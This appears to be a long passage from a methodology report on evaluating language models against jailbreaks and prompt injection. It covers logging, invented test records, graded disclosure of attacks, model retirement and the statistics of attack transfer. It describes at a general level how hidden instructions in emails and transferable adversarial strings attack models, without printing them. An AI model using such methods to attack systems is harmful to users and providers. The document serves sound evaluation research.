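Most of the record stays the same throughout a study, so the team can write that part once. It includes the evaluation code, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the set of attacks, the judge's prompt and the rules for counting errors. The team should freeze it before the final runs and give it a version number that changes with every edit.

The log of each call should contain whatever could change without the team's knowledge. For a hosted model, this includes at least the time, the model name returned, any record of a fallback model, the provider's request ID, the reason the answer stopped and any error message. The software should also save the settings it actually sent, because a bug can drop the temperature from a request while the study's documentation still lists it. Each retry should have its own entry, linked to the original call.

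The weights of a downloaded model can't change between calls, but somebody may load a different file when restarting the server. The evaluator should therefore check the file hashes and record the software version at every start. For each call, the log then needs only the time, the random seed, the exact input tokens, the output and the server start the call belongs to.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, including what an agent did in its environment. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, and recording the settings the team tried and discarded. Without these records, a reader who sees a 3% success rate can't tell whether the team tried one system prompt or chose the safest of thirty.

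Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep less of the record. If each of the 6,000 runs reported in the email study made five calls with 20 kilobytes of text each, the logs would take up about 600 megabytes. Removing private data and harmful text before sharing the logs is more work than storing them.

### Two invented records

The following records are invented. A team runs the email-forwarding test from the earlier example on a hosted model and an open-weight one, with 20 scenarios, 10 attacks and five repeats.

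| Field | Invented hosted model | Invented open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Requested model-x-2026-03-01; same name returned on every call; weights and quantization not disclosed | example-lab/model-y-32b, commit 3fa9…; 8-bit copy made by the team; hashes of all files in the appendix; no adapter |
| Access route and provider | Developer's own API; standard paid account; requests sent from Germany; server region not disclosed | Downloaded May 28, 2026; run on the team's own server |
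| Dates and times | June 2, 08:10 UTC, to June 4, 17:45 UTC, 2026 | June 8, 09:00 UTC, to June 9, 21:30 UTC, 2026 |
| Configuration | System prompt v3; default temperature, value not disclosed; reasoning effort "medium"; up to 4,000 output tokens per call | System prompt v3; temperature 0.7; seeds 1 to 1,000; template from the same commit, with its date fixed; engine version 2.3; two GPUs; batches of up to 16 |
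| Safeguards | Provider's standard filters on; versions not disclosed | None |
| Agent software and tools | Mail agent 1.4, commit 9be2…; can search, read and send; at most 15 steps | Same |
| Attacker and judge models | Fixed attacks, set v2; no attacker model during the test; a program checks the fake outbox | Same |
| Evaluation code | Commit 41fd…; package list in the appendix | Same |
| Number of attempts | 1,000 runs, one attempt each | 1,000 runs, one attempt each |
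| Errors and refusals | 30 timeouts, each repeated once and then completed; 52 runs blocked by a filter and counted as failed attacks | 4 crashes, each repeated once and then completed; 61 runs with invalid tool calls, counted as failed attacks |
| Successful attacks | 48 (4.8%) | 212 (21.2%) |
| One logged call | June 2, 08:12:31 UTC; run 17, call 3, first try; request number 88213; stopped for a tool call; 1,912 tokens in, 88 out | June 8, 09:03:05 UTC; run 17, call 3, first try; server start 1; seed 17; input tokens saved; stopped for a tool call |

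The number of blocked runs helps readers interpret the gap between 4.8% and 21.2%. Even if all 52 blocked attacks would have succeeded without the filter, Model X's rate would be only 10%, less than half of Model Y's, so the visible blocks can't explain the whole difference. A hidden system prompt, the different sampling settings, or the team's quantization of Model Y might still explain it.

The 61 invalid tool calls limit the conclusion about Model Y. In those runs, the agent may have tried to forward the messages and failed because it wrote the command incorrectly. A team that repaired the tool interface could measure a success rate of up to 27.3% with the same weights.

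A second team can closely rebuild the tested system from Model Y's files and settings, but for Model X it can only send the same requests to the same model name and compare the recorded dates with the provider's announcements.

### What the guidance covers and whom it binds

Only a few companies have binding duties that concern such records. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must meet the obligations for models with "systemic risk", and the EU's code of practice sets out one way to do so. According to the International Network's guide, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories' evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of these models, not to AI systems built on them.

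The code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a provider can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means, and gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement. The European Commission describes the number of companies concerned as small, and the chapter's drafters assumed about 5 to 15, according to *AI Act Documents*. Outside researchers, such as a university group testing the same models, don't have to follow the code and can't rely on it to get a provider's records.

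The American documents are voluntary drafts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft guide with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. The comment period closed on March 31, and the International Network's guide still linked to the draft in July.

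The other draft, AI 200-2, is much broader. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments of any AI system, from statistical models to agents. Each assessment combines data from several tests, called "events", to measure the concepts that the organization is interested in. The framework helps an organization decide what to test, but it is not a list of fields for identifying the tested model. Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

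McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for the reports that developers publish with new models. It includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the model used for grading and the number of runs. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but the researchers expect it to be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. For jailbreak tests, it would also need an item for the attacker model.

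| Guidance | Status | Scope | Record of the tested model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluations must be reproducible |
| International Network | Advice, July 2026 | Automated capability tests | Version, provider, code commit, settings, safeguards, full logs |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Practices for running tests and reporting results |
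| NIST AI 200-2 | Voluntary draft, August 2026 | Any AI system | A method for designing assessments |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Researchers' proposal, August 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Exact version, safeguards, grader model, number of runs |
| Reuel and colleagues | Database in use, June 2026 | Public benchmark results | Temperature and output limit; for agents also the test software, plan and limits |
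| ISED | Advice, undated | Evaluations of all kinds | Version, settings, prompts, judge model and its prompt |

None of these documents is a standard written for jailbreak or prompt-injection tests. The International Network's guide comes closest in its detail, but it excludes safeguard tests, even automated ones. It also leaves agent evaluations to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. Security evaluators can still use its rules for logs because they need the same information about versions and settings.

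Evaluation Cards are the only item in the table that already collects results from thousands of models, but they can obscure which version of a model was tested. Reuel and colleagues treat "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as names for the same model and map such variants to stable identifiers, which makes it easier to compare benchmark scores from many sources. A security evaluator who submits results should also keep the original name, because an alias and a snapshot may have pointed to different systems on the day of the test.

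The Canadian guide from ISED also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. A security study should mention free credits, early access and any right the developer had to review the report, since these could affect what the team tested or published.

### Publishing the record without publishing the attack

Publishing a jailbreak with its target and settings lets readers check the result, but the same details may help someone misuse the model. If researchers withhold all of them, readers have to take the reported success rate on trust.

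ISED proposes different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results. Governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities, to repair their models. For jailbreaks, ISED suggests sending the methods securely to developers or to government institutions such as members of the International Network, and giving the public only a description too general to reconstruct the attack from.

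This approach would leave almost the whole record of the invented email study public. Dates, commit hashes, sampling settings and error counts rarely help an attacker. The team could publish both records with the success rates and describe the attacks as "ten instructions hidden in email text". A government institute would get the exact instructions and the full logs, and each developer would get the instructions that worked on its own model. If an attack works only with one unusual setting, the team should keep that setting out of the public record too.

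ISED advises evaluators to withhold "all features" of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could help malicious actors. This wording is broad enough that a cautious team could use it to justify hiding the judge's prompt or the number of attempts, although readers can't interpret a success rate without them. Teams should decide field by field what to withhold and say what they have left out.

Graded disclosure also leaves the public dependent on people who have seen the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement in its report. The statement is most useful if it specifies what the third party checked, because "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that the reviewers reran the attacks or read a summary.

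Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organizations such as national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A small academic team may have no similar arrangement. It can still report an attack to the developer, but a developer with an interest in the result is a poor independent witness.

Teams have less reason to withhold attacks that are already public. CAISI chose from 31 publicly known attacks for its test of GLM-5.2, and a team that uses public attacks can usually cite the source and version. An attack that one provider has blocked can still do harm elsewhere. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the late-2025 competition also worked on other companies' models, so publishing them after a fix to Opus could have exposed those companies' customers.

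Publishing test data also affects later tests. ISED warns that developers may train models on the published data, and that withholding only a small part does little to prevent this. A developer who receives the email attacks may train its model against those exact sentences. A later drop in the success rate would show that the model resists those sentences, but not that it resists hidden instructions in general. The team could report every type of attack that worked, so that the developer can fix the weakness, but withhold some scenarios and wordings for the retest.

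A team that withholds its attacks can commit to them publicly by printing a hash of the attack file in the paper. If an auditor gets the file later, a matching hash proves that the team hasn't changed the attacks since publication. The team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short attack and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

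## What can still be checked after a model is updated or retired?

Evaluators who kept good records can still check much of a security result after the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. They can recompute the statistics and rescore the stored answers. They can collect new answers from the same system only if someone preserved it, because a test on its successor measures a different system.

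### From stored results to a successor

Recomputing the statistics requires only the stored result of each attempt, and it can reveal overconfident conclusions as well as arithmetic mistakes. For example, a paper might report 30 successes in 100 attempts, with a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points. The stored results show that the team tried ten requests ten times each, and that all 30 successes came from three requests. If each request counts as one observation, the margin of error grows to about 30 points.

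Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, checked a ranking of eight open models based on how consistently each turned a prompt into a structured list of its rules and conditions. Within ten weeks of the measurements, four of the models were no longer available from the hosting service. Sarkar resampled the prompts 10,000 times and ranked the models again each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the samples, while the best stayed first in only 68%, so the stored data support the claim about which model is worst but not which is best. The task wasn't a security one, but the same check would work for security tasks.

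Sarkar couldn't check everything from stored data. A DeepSeek model had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts, and Sarkar later realized that the test program's own time limit was the most likely cause. By then the service had withdrawn the model, so nobody could repeat the test with a longer limit. Sarkar also had no raw answers for one of the eight ranked models, because the test program didn't yet save them when it ran that model.

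Researchers can rescore stored transcripts with another judge to check whether answers were correctly counted as successes. Hong and colleagues published all 166,200 answers to harmful requests from their main experiment, with settings and labels, so anyone can apply a new judge without querying the target models. Rescoring can show that a reported success rate is wrong, but not how the model would have answered a different prompt.

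Rerunning the attack on a preserved version can confirm or refute the original measurement, provided that the filters, prompts and settings are also preserved. Testing a successor shows whether the weakness persists. The original finding becomes more credible if the attack still works, but may still have been correct if the attack fails.

### From 30% to 2%

In a hypothetical case, a team reports in March that 60 of 200 jailbreak attempts on a hosted model succeeded (30%). In November, a second team sends the same prompts to the same model name, and 4 of 200 succeed (2%). The difference is 28 points, give or take 7, so chance can't explain it. There are at least four other possible explanations:

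- The provider learned of the attack and repaired a filter.
- The provider changed the weights, system prompt or serving software for another reason, and the attack stopped working as a side effect.
- The second team used a different method, such as a stricter judge or a different system prompt.
- The first team made an error, for example by counting refusals as successes.

As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, a team that can't tell whether the system has changed can't distinguish between these explanations. Such a team can still narrow them down.

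| Check | Result | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second team's judge scores the March answers | About 60 successes | The choice of judge doesn't explain the drop |
| Same | About 4 successes | The choice of judge could explain the whole drop |
| First team's code runs on the November service | About 30% | The second team's method differed |
| Same | About 2% | A repair, another change or an original error remains possible |
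| Second team's code runs on the frozen March version | About 30% | The service changed |
| Same | About 2% | The methods differed or the first team made an error |

Only the last check needs a frozen version. Without one, the teams may find that both judges agree and that the first team's code also gets 2% in November. The difference in results could then come from a repair, an unrelated change, or an error that left no trace in the stored answers, such as the first team sending its prompts to the wrong model.

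Even with a frozen version, evaluators can't tell a deliberate repair from a side effect unless they can turn the filter on and off separately or the provider publishes dated changes. The logs may help narrow down the cause. If a filter blocked 150 of the 196 failed attempts in November and hardly any in March, the most likely explanation is a new or stricter filter. Whatever the cause, the second team can say that the attack no longer works on this service with the team's setup, but not that it has refuted the first result.

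### The withdrawal of Codex

OpenAI put many researchers in this position in March 2023, when it withdrew Codex, a family of code-writing models offered as a free, limited beta since 2021. It announced the shutdown on March 20, three days before it was due to take effect. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, found 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. This is a rough count of the affected work, because it misses papers published elsewhere and may include some that mentioned Codex without using it.

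OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement for Codex. According to a user in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, the main Codex model accepted about 8,000 tokens and the replacement only 4,096, so the user's prompts of more than 5,000 tokens no longer fit. Some old tests therefore couldn't run on the replacement.

After much criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep supporting Codex for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) also quotes a spokesperson who emphasized that Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start. That is a reasonable answer to companies that had built products on Codex, but it doesn't help readers who want to check a published paper. Researchers had to apply for access, and AI Snake Oil complained that OpenAI hadn't said who qualified or how long access would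 last.

The largest model did stay online. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) reports a short failure in June, and OpenAI's list of retirements gives a second shutdown date of January 4, 2024, so researchers with access apparently had about nine more months to use it.

AI Snake Oil also predicted that research on newer OpenAI models would be almost impossible to reproduce, because the company kept snapshots for only three months. This proved too pessimistic, as OpenAI kept the first GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, until March 26, 2026. But OpenAI had announced that from January 2024 only existing users could keep using that snapshot, so a new team might not have had access for its last two years.

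### Notice periods and retirements in 2026

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, so a serious security finding could lead it to retire the affected model sooner. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on the cloud services they run themselves, so a model may remain available there longer.

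The table gives the dates on the developers' own services for some models from the evaluations described earlier.

| Model | Role in the evaluation | Notice | End of access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0314 | Target in the secret-key game | September 26, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Comparison in CAISI's test of DeepSeek | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Target in the secret-key game | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
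| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subject of an AISI estimate of cyber ability | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Comparison in CAISI's test of DeepSeek | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Main judge in Hong and colleagues' study | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Most robust model in the late-2025 competition | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 |

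According to OpenAI's schedule, eight of the ten snapshots from the secret-key game were retired by October 23, 2026, and the other two will be retired in January 2027. Researchers can therefore no longer recheck the large difference between the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots through OpenAI's standard API. Of the American models in CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek, only gpt-oss, which has public weights, will still be available after December 11.

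OpenAI gave only three months' notice for its last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, although they appear to be generally available models. Its retirement page doesn't explain the shorter period. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes the notice for the October 23 retirements, which also covered o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, as the largest to date. It cites trackers that estimate a model's typical life at 6 to 12 months. Retirement dates suggest that leading models last slightly longer, since Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and GPT-5 will have lasted 16.

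Academic publishing is slow enough that a model may be retired before a paper mentioning it appears. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts of biomedical papers and extracted 8,931 mentions of specific models. In 42% of cases, the provider had already retired the model at publication or planned to do so within two years. Of the 172 papers mentioning Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after its retirement. The share for security papers may differ. The biomedical figure is also out of date, because the researchers counted GPT-4o, their second most common model, as having no retirement date.

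Providers can remove settings and tools before they retire a model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. An evaluator who wants to repeat an old test at temperature 0 has to use an earlier API version and a model that still accepts the setting. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run tests, and its stored reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. Teams that hadn't exported their tests and prompts by then could lose them.

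### Who can use a preserved model

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover filters or serving software, or give outsiders a right to use the weights. Anthropic lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models, but says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

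Outsiders can sometimes still get access to a retired model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it in its app for paying users and on the API by request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve requests liberally, but doesn't commit to the same for other models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says users can also request certain other retired models "in special cases", at standard prices.

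A security researcher who regains access to an old Anthropic model could still lose their account for repeating the old attack. Anthropic offers free credits for safety research, but recipients get no exemption from its usage policy, even if they study jailbreaks. The company instead directs them to its bug bounty, or to an internal approval process if they already work closely with an employee.

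OpenAI's retirement policy contains no promise to preserve weights. Under the policy, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is probably too expensive for most academic groups. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in credits, but only for publicly available models.

### Frozen or current models

Frozen models let others check results, because nobody can repeat a test on a system that no longer exists. They also allow comparisons over time. If the models, attacks and judge all change between two rounds, a lower attack success rate could come from any of them. An old model can still provide good evidence about a method, such as whether a defence reduces successful attacks compared with no defence.

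The argument for testing current models is that people use them and attackers target them. A company can't judge the product it is about to buy from a test of a retired chatbot, even if the test is reproducible. Attack methods improve, and developers may train new models on published attacks, so a good score on an old test can be falsely reassuring. Keeping every old model online would also use computing capacity that providers want for new ones.

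Evaluators can resolve much of this disagreement by saying what the result is for. A buyer needs a recent test of the current service, while a researcher who claims a defence works should use a version others can run. Anyone claiming progress needs both, because they are comparing current models with earlier ones.

### An anchor in every round

To measure progress, evaluators can include an open-weight anchor model, with the same files and settings, in every round of tests on the newest hosted models. Because the anchor doesn't change, a larger change in its success rate than chance would explain shows that the test has become easier or harder.

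Suppose that attacks succeed 40% of the time on the anchor and 20% on a company's flagship in the first round. In the second round, with new attacks, they succeed 60% of the time on the anchor and again 20% on the company's new flagship. The unchanged 20% suggests no progress, but the attacks have become stronger. If h is the success rate on the hosted model and a the rate on the anchor, the evaluator can compare them with

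D = log[h / (1 − h)] − log[a / (1 − a)]

D falls from −0.98 to −1.79. With 1,000 independent runs per model and round, the margin of error on this change is about ±0.28, so the new flagship is more robust relative to the anchor than the old one was. If the new attacks had raised the odds of success on the old flagship as much as they did on the anchor, they would have succeeded on the old flagship about 36% of the time.

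That condition may not hold if the new attacks exploit a weakness that only the anchor has, which would make the hosted model look better than it is. Using two or three anchors from different developers reduces this risk. The anchors should also be capable enough to understand the attacks.

Sarkar's study shows why two rounds of testing need enough models in common. The second round used different prompts, and only four models appeared in both rounds. Their rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.80), but the result was far from significant. In an exact test, even identical rankings would give a two-sided p-value of 0.083 with four models, compared with 0.017 with five.

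An anchor also stops being useful once nearly every attack succeeds on it, because it can no longer show that attacks are getting stronger. The evaluators then need to run the old anchor and its replacement together for at least one round. In every round, they should also have the judge score the same set of old answers, to catch changes in the judge. In the email study, one anchor would add 1,000 runs to the 6,000 for the six flagships.

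### When to test again

Repeating a full evaluation after every update would cost too much, and many updates don't affect the claim. A team can decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New weights, or an alias that points to a new snapshot | The full evaluation |
| New filter or provider's system prompt | All tests with safeguards on |
| New tools or permissions for an agent | Prompt-injection tests and tests of attack ability with those tools |
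| New default reasoning effort | A sample of every test |
| New fallback model | Attacks that trigger the fallback |
| New serving software or hardware | A short set of attacks, and the rest only if the results shift |
| New judge | Scoring of stored answers with both judges |
| Newly published attack | That attack on the current system |
| Retirement notice | Any disputed result, while the model still runs |

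Because providers don't announce every change, the team also needs to monitor the model regularly and set a date after which it repeats the main tests even if it has found no change. The retirement notice is easy to overlook, but it gives the team a last chance to collect missing answers from the model. Anthropic's minimum notice is 60 days, which may be too short to wait for a journal's reviewers to ask for those answers.

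### Audits of systems that have changed

An audit report can remain accurate about the system the auditor tested. A certificate also assures customers that the system they use now meets the standard, which may be wrong after an unannounced change. Ristea and Mavroudis note that auditors who can't detect changes have to either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly involving an uncertified system, and both are burdensome.

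The Grok case of late 2025, which involved sexualised images of minors, shows how hard it can be to check a repair. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. To test the repair, an outsider would have to send the same requests to the faulty and repaired versions, but outsiders don't know which versions those were. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the audit trail was "effectively broken". This is somewhat too strong, since they cite no earlier audit of Grok that the change invalidated. xAI may also have internal records that regulators can obtain, though independent researchers can't rely on getting them.

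Two laws address modified AI systems, but both leave room for judgement. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified frontier model, and requires large developers to justify material changes to their published safety framework. This is narrower than Ristea and Mavroudis's summary, which says developers must disclose and justify any "substantial modification". The EU AI Act calls for a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. For models with systemic risk, the Act relies on the provider to keep assessing risk.

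A provider could reasonably decide that retraining a jailbreak filter isn't a substantial modification of the model, even if it changes an attack's success rate from 2% to 30%. A certificate for a hosted system should therefore set its own, stricter terms. It could name the snapshot and the version of each safeguard, require the provider to report changes to either, and expire on a fixed date. A new filter would then suspend only the findings that depend on it, until the auditor repeated the tests behind them, and a new snapshot would end the certificate.

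## How far do results carry over to models that were not tested?

Security results carry over only partly to untested models. A single success proves that an attack can work on the model tested. Successes on many models can make it likely that the attack works on most others, but they can't prove that it works on all of them, because the next model may resist it and one clear failure is enough to refute the claim.

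A failed attack is also weak evidence that stronger ones would fail. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, that attack's success rate on the model is probably below 3%, but a different attack might succeed every time. In the late-2025 competition, for example, no attack carried over from Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks developed on Opus itself did.

### The surrogate fallacy in published papers

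Researchers often apply their results to models they did not test, without enough evidence that the results carry over. Evertz and colleagues call this the surrogate fallacy and found it in 34 of the 72 security papers they reviewed (47.2%). It was fully present in 14 papers, partly present in 19 and likely present in one. Only five of the 34 papers discussed the problem.

The reviewers counted a paper only if it made an explicit claim about something it hadn't tested. One example in their guidelines is a paper that tests an attack on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and claims that it works on much larger or proprietary models such as GPT. They also counted papers that extended a result to an untested quantization level or from the API to the web interface. If a claim was very vague, for instance that "LLMs" can't decipher a certain kind of obfuscated code, the reviewers marked the fallacy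 as partly present.

The guidelines also told reviewers to ignore vague implications, so they had to decide for themselves whether a vague statement was a claim or only an implication. That may be one reason they agreed so poorly on this label. The 14 papers with the fallacy throughout (19.4%) are probably the clearer cases. The label doesn't mean that a claim was false, and some of the 34 papers may contain correct claims about untested models.

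### From five models to a sixth

In a hypothetical test, an attack succeeds at rates of 10, 20, 35, 50 and 60% on five models, with 200 attempts on each. The mean x̄ is 35%, and the standard deviation s between the models is 20.6 percentage points. If the n tested models are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the population's mean is

x̄ ± t × s / √n

and the 95% prediction interval for one more model from the same population is

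x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is 2.78 for five models. The prediction interval is much wider because a single model can be far from the mean, even if the mean is known exactly.

| Claim about the success rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| Average of these five models | 32 to 38% |
| Average of all models in the population | 9 to 61% |
| A sixth model | 0 to 98% |

The formula gives a lower limit of −28% for the sixth model, which is impossible, so the table cuts it off at zero. The normal distribution behind the formula is therefore only a rough approximation here. Still, five results that differ this much are a poor basis for predicting the next model's result.

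More attempts per model would narrow only the first interval. More models would narrow the second, but the third would stay wide because the models themselves differ. With 20 models and the same spread, the interval for the mean would be 25 to 45%, and the interval for the next model would still be 0 to 79%.

Evaluators rarely calculate any of this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

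### Twelve vulnerable models from four families

An evaluator can also classify each model as vulnerable or not by a fixed rule and estimate the share of vulnerable models. If that share is θ, the chance that all 12 models in a random sample are vulnerable is θ¹². The 95% lower bound is the value of θ at which this chance is 5%:

θ = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

Even if an attack succeeds on all 12 models tested, more than a fifth of models could still be resistant. To raise the lower confidence bound on the share of vulnerable models to 95%, the evaluator would need to test 59 models and find all of them vulnerable.

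The bound is lower if the 12 models come from only four families, with three models from each. Models in a family often share training data and safety training, so the second and third add less information than the first. If n models come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is ρ, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent models. With ρ = 0.6, this gives 12 / 2.2, or about 5.5 models, and the lower bound falls to 0.05^(1/5.5), or about 58%. If models in a family always behaved alike, the 12 would count as four, with a bound of 47%.

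This correction is a heuristic. The formula for n_eff describes the precision of an average, and a bound computed from a fractional number of models is not guaranteed to be valid. The evaluator also has to take the correlation from other studies, because 12 identical results contain no information about how much families differ.

All these calculations assume random sampling, but researchers usually choose models for their prominence, price or availability, and nobody has a complete list to draw from. The family correction is needed because researchers tend to pick a few families and then test several models from each. It would be unnecessary if they drew 12 models one at a time at random from a complete list. Even a random sample of today's models wouldn't represent next year's, whose developers may have trained them on the published attack.

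### Mixed-effects models

Evaluators with enough data can estimate the influence of models, families and attacks together with a mixed-effects model, a type of statistical regression. It combines fixed effects, which are separate estimates for particular things such as GPT-4.1, with random effects, which treat the things tested as a sample from a larger population. For an attack a on a model m from family f, it could take the form

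log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + F_f + M_m + A_a + I_am

Here p is the probability of success and μ is the overall level. F_f measures how far the model's family differs from other families, M_m how far the model differs from the rest of its family, and A_a the attack's general strength. The interaction I_am measures how unusually well or badly an attack works on one particular model. If the interactions vary widely, an attack's average success on other models poorly predicts its success on a new one.

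The regression estimates a variance for each random effect. On this log-odds scale, the correlation between two models from the same family is

ρ = σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_M²)

For example, a typical attack might have an overall level corresponding to a 35% success rate, with σ_F² = 0.6 and σ_M² = 0.4, so ρ is again 0.6. Without the interaction, the attack's success rate on a model from an untested family would lie between 7% and 79% in 95% of cases. If earlier tests had shown that the family was average, the range would narrow to 13–65%.

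Those ranges treat the variances as known, but a handful of families is too few to estimate them well. A standard deviation estimated from four values has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With 12 models from four families, the regression's estimate of how much families differ will be little better than a guess, however many attacks the evaluator runs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) recommends mixed-effects models for AI benchmarks. It analyses 22 leading language models on three general benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like those in the set. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the benchmark questions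 are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The population in AI 800-3 consists of test questions, not AI models. The method can therefore support conclusions about how any of the 22 tested models would do on new questions, but not about how an untested model would do on the same questions. Security evaluators can apply it directly to generalize from the attacks they tried to similar ones. To generalize to other models, they need the random terms for model and family, and a sample of models that justifies those terms.

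*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) takes the more usual approach. Several language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and the analysis used fixed effects for the models and questions and a random effect for the papers. The analysis can therefore test whether a named model differs from the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on similar papers, but it can't show how well language models in general do the task.

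Mixed-effects models can also show where the variation comes from. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. A similar analysis of a 17% attack success rate could show whether a few attacks work nearly every time or all of them work occasionally. A developer can block a few reliable attacks individually, but blocking individual attacks does little when all of them work occasionally.

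### The attack strings of 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made the best-known claim that attacks carry over. They used an automated search on small open models to find strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models not used in the search. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

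The original results already included a major exception to the claim that the strings were "universal". Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings worked better on GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open models used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, models from different organizations can be related in ways their names don't show, and a sample sorted by developer may contain fewer independent families than it seems to.

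Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the same search method with 13 open models. The title of the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), is more cautious, and its abstract describes the strings as "not consistently transferable". To separate the effect of a string from a model's ordinary willingness to answer, the researchers measured

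ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the string − ASR without it)

Strings developed on Vicuna worked to some extent on a few other open models, such as Koala-7B. The average gain was close to zero on six models that developers had trained for safety using human or AI preferences (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). Strings developed on the smaller Llama 2 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Two other attack methods gave similarly inconsistent results.

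Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original scoring rule and got similar success rates on four of the original open models. They conclude that the two studies don't contradict each other and that their own broader choice of models explains the different conclusions. The 2023 strings worked on some other models, but not all of them.

The 2024 study used only 25 harmful requests, and the researchers chose not to draw conclusions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI might have blocked the strings in the meantime and its filters were unknown. The study also doesn't show that the six resistant models were secure. Even a direct search on the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 points, but the researchers always took the model's most likely answer. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeated sampling at high randomness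 can get harmful answers from Llama 2 even without an attack.

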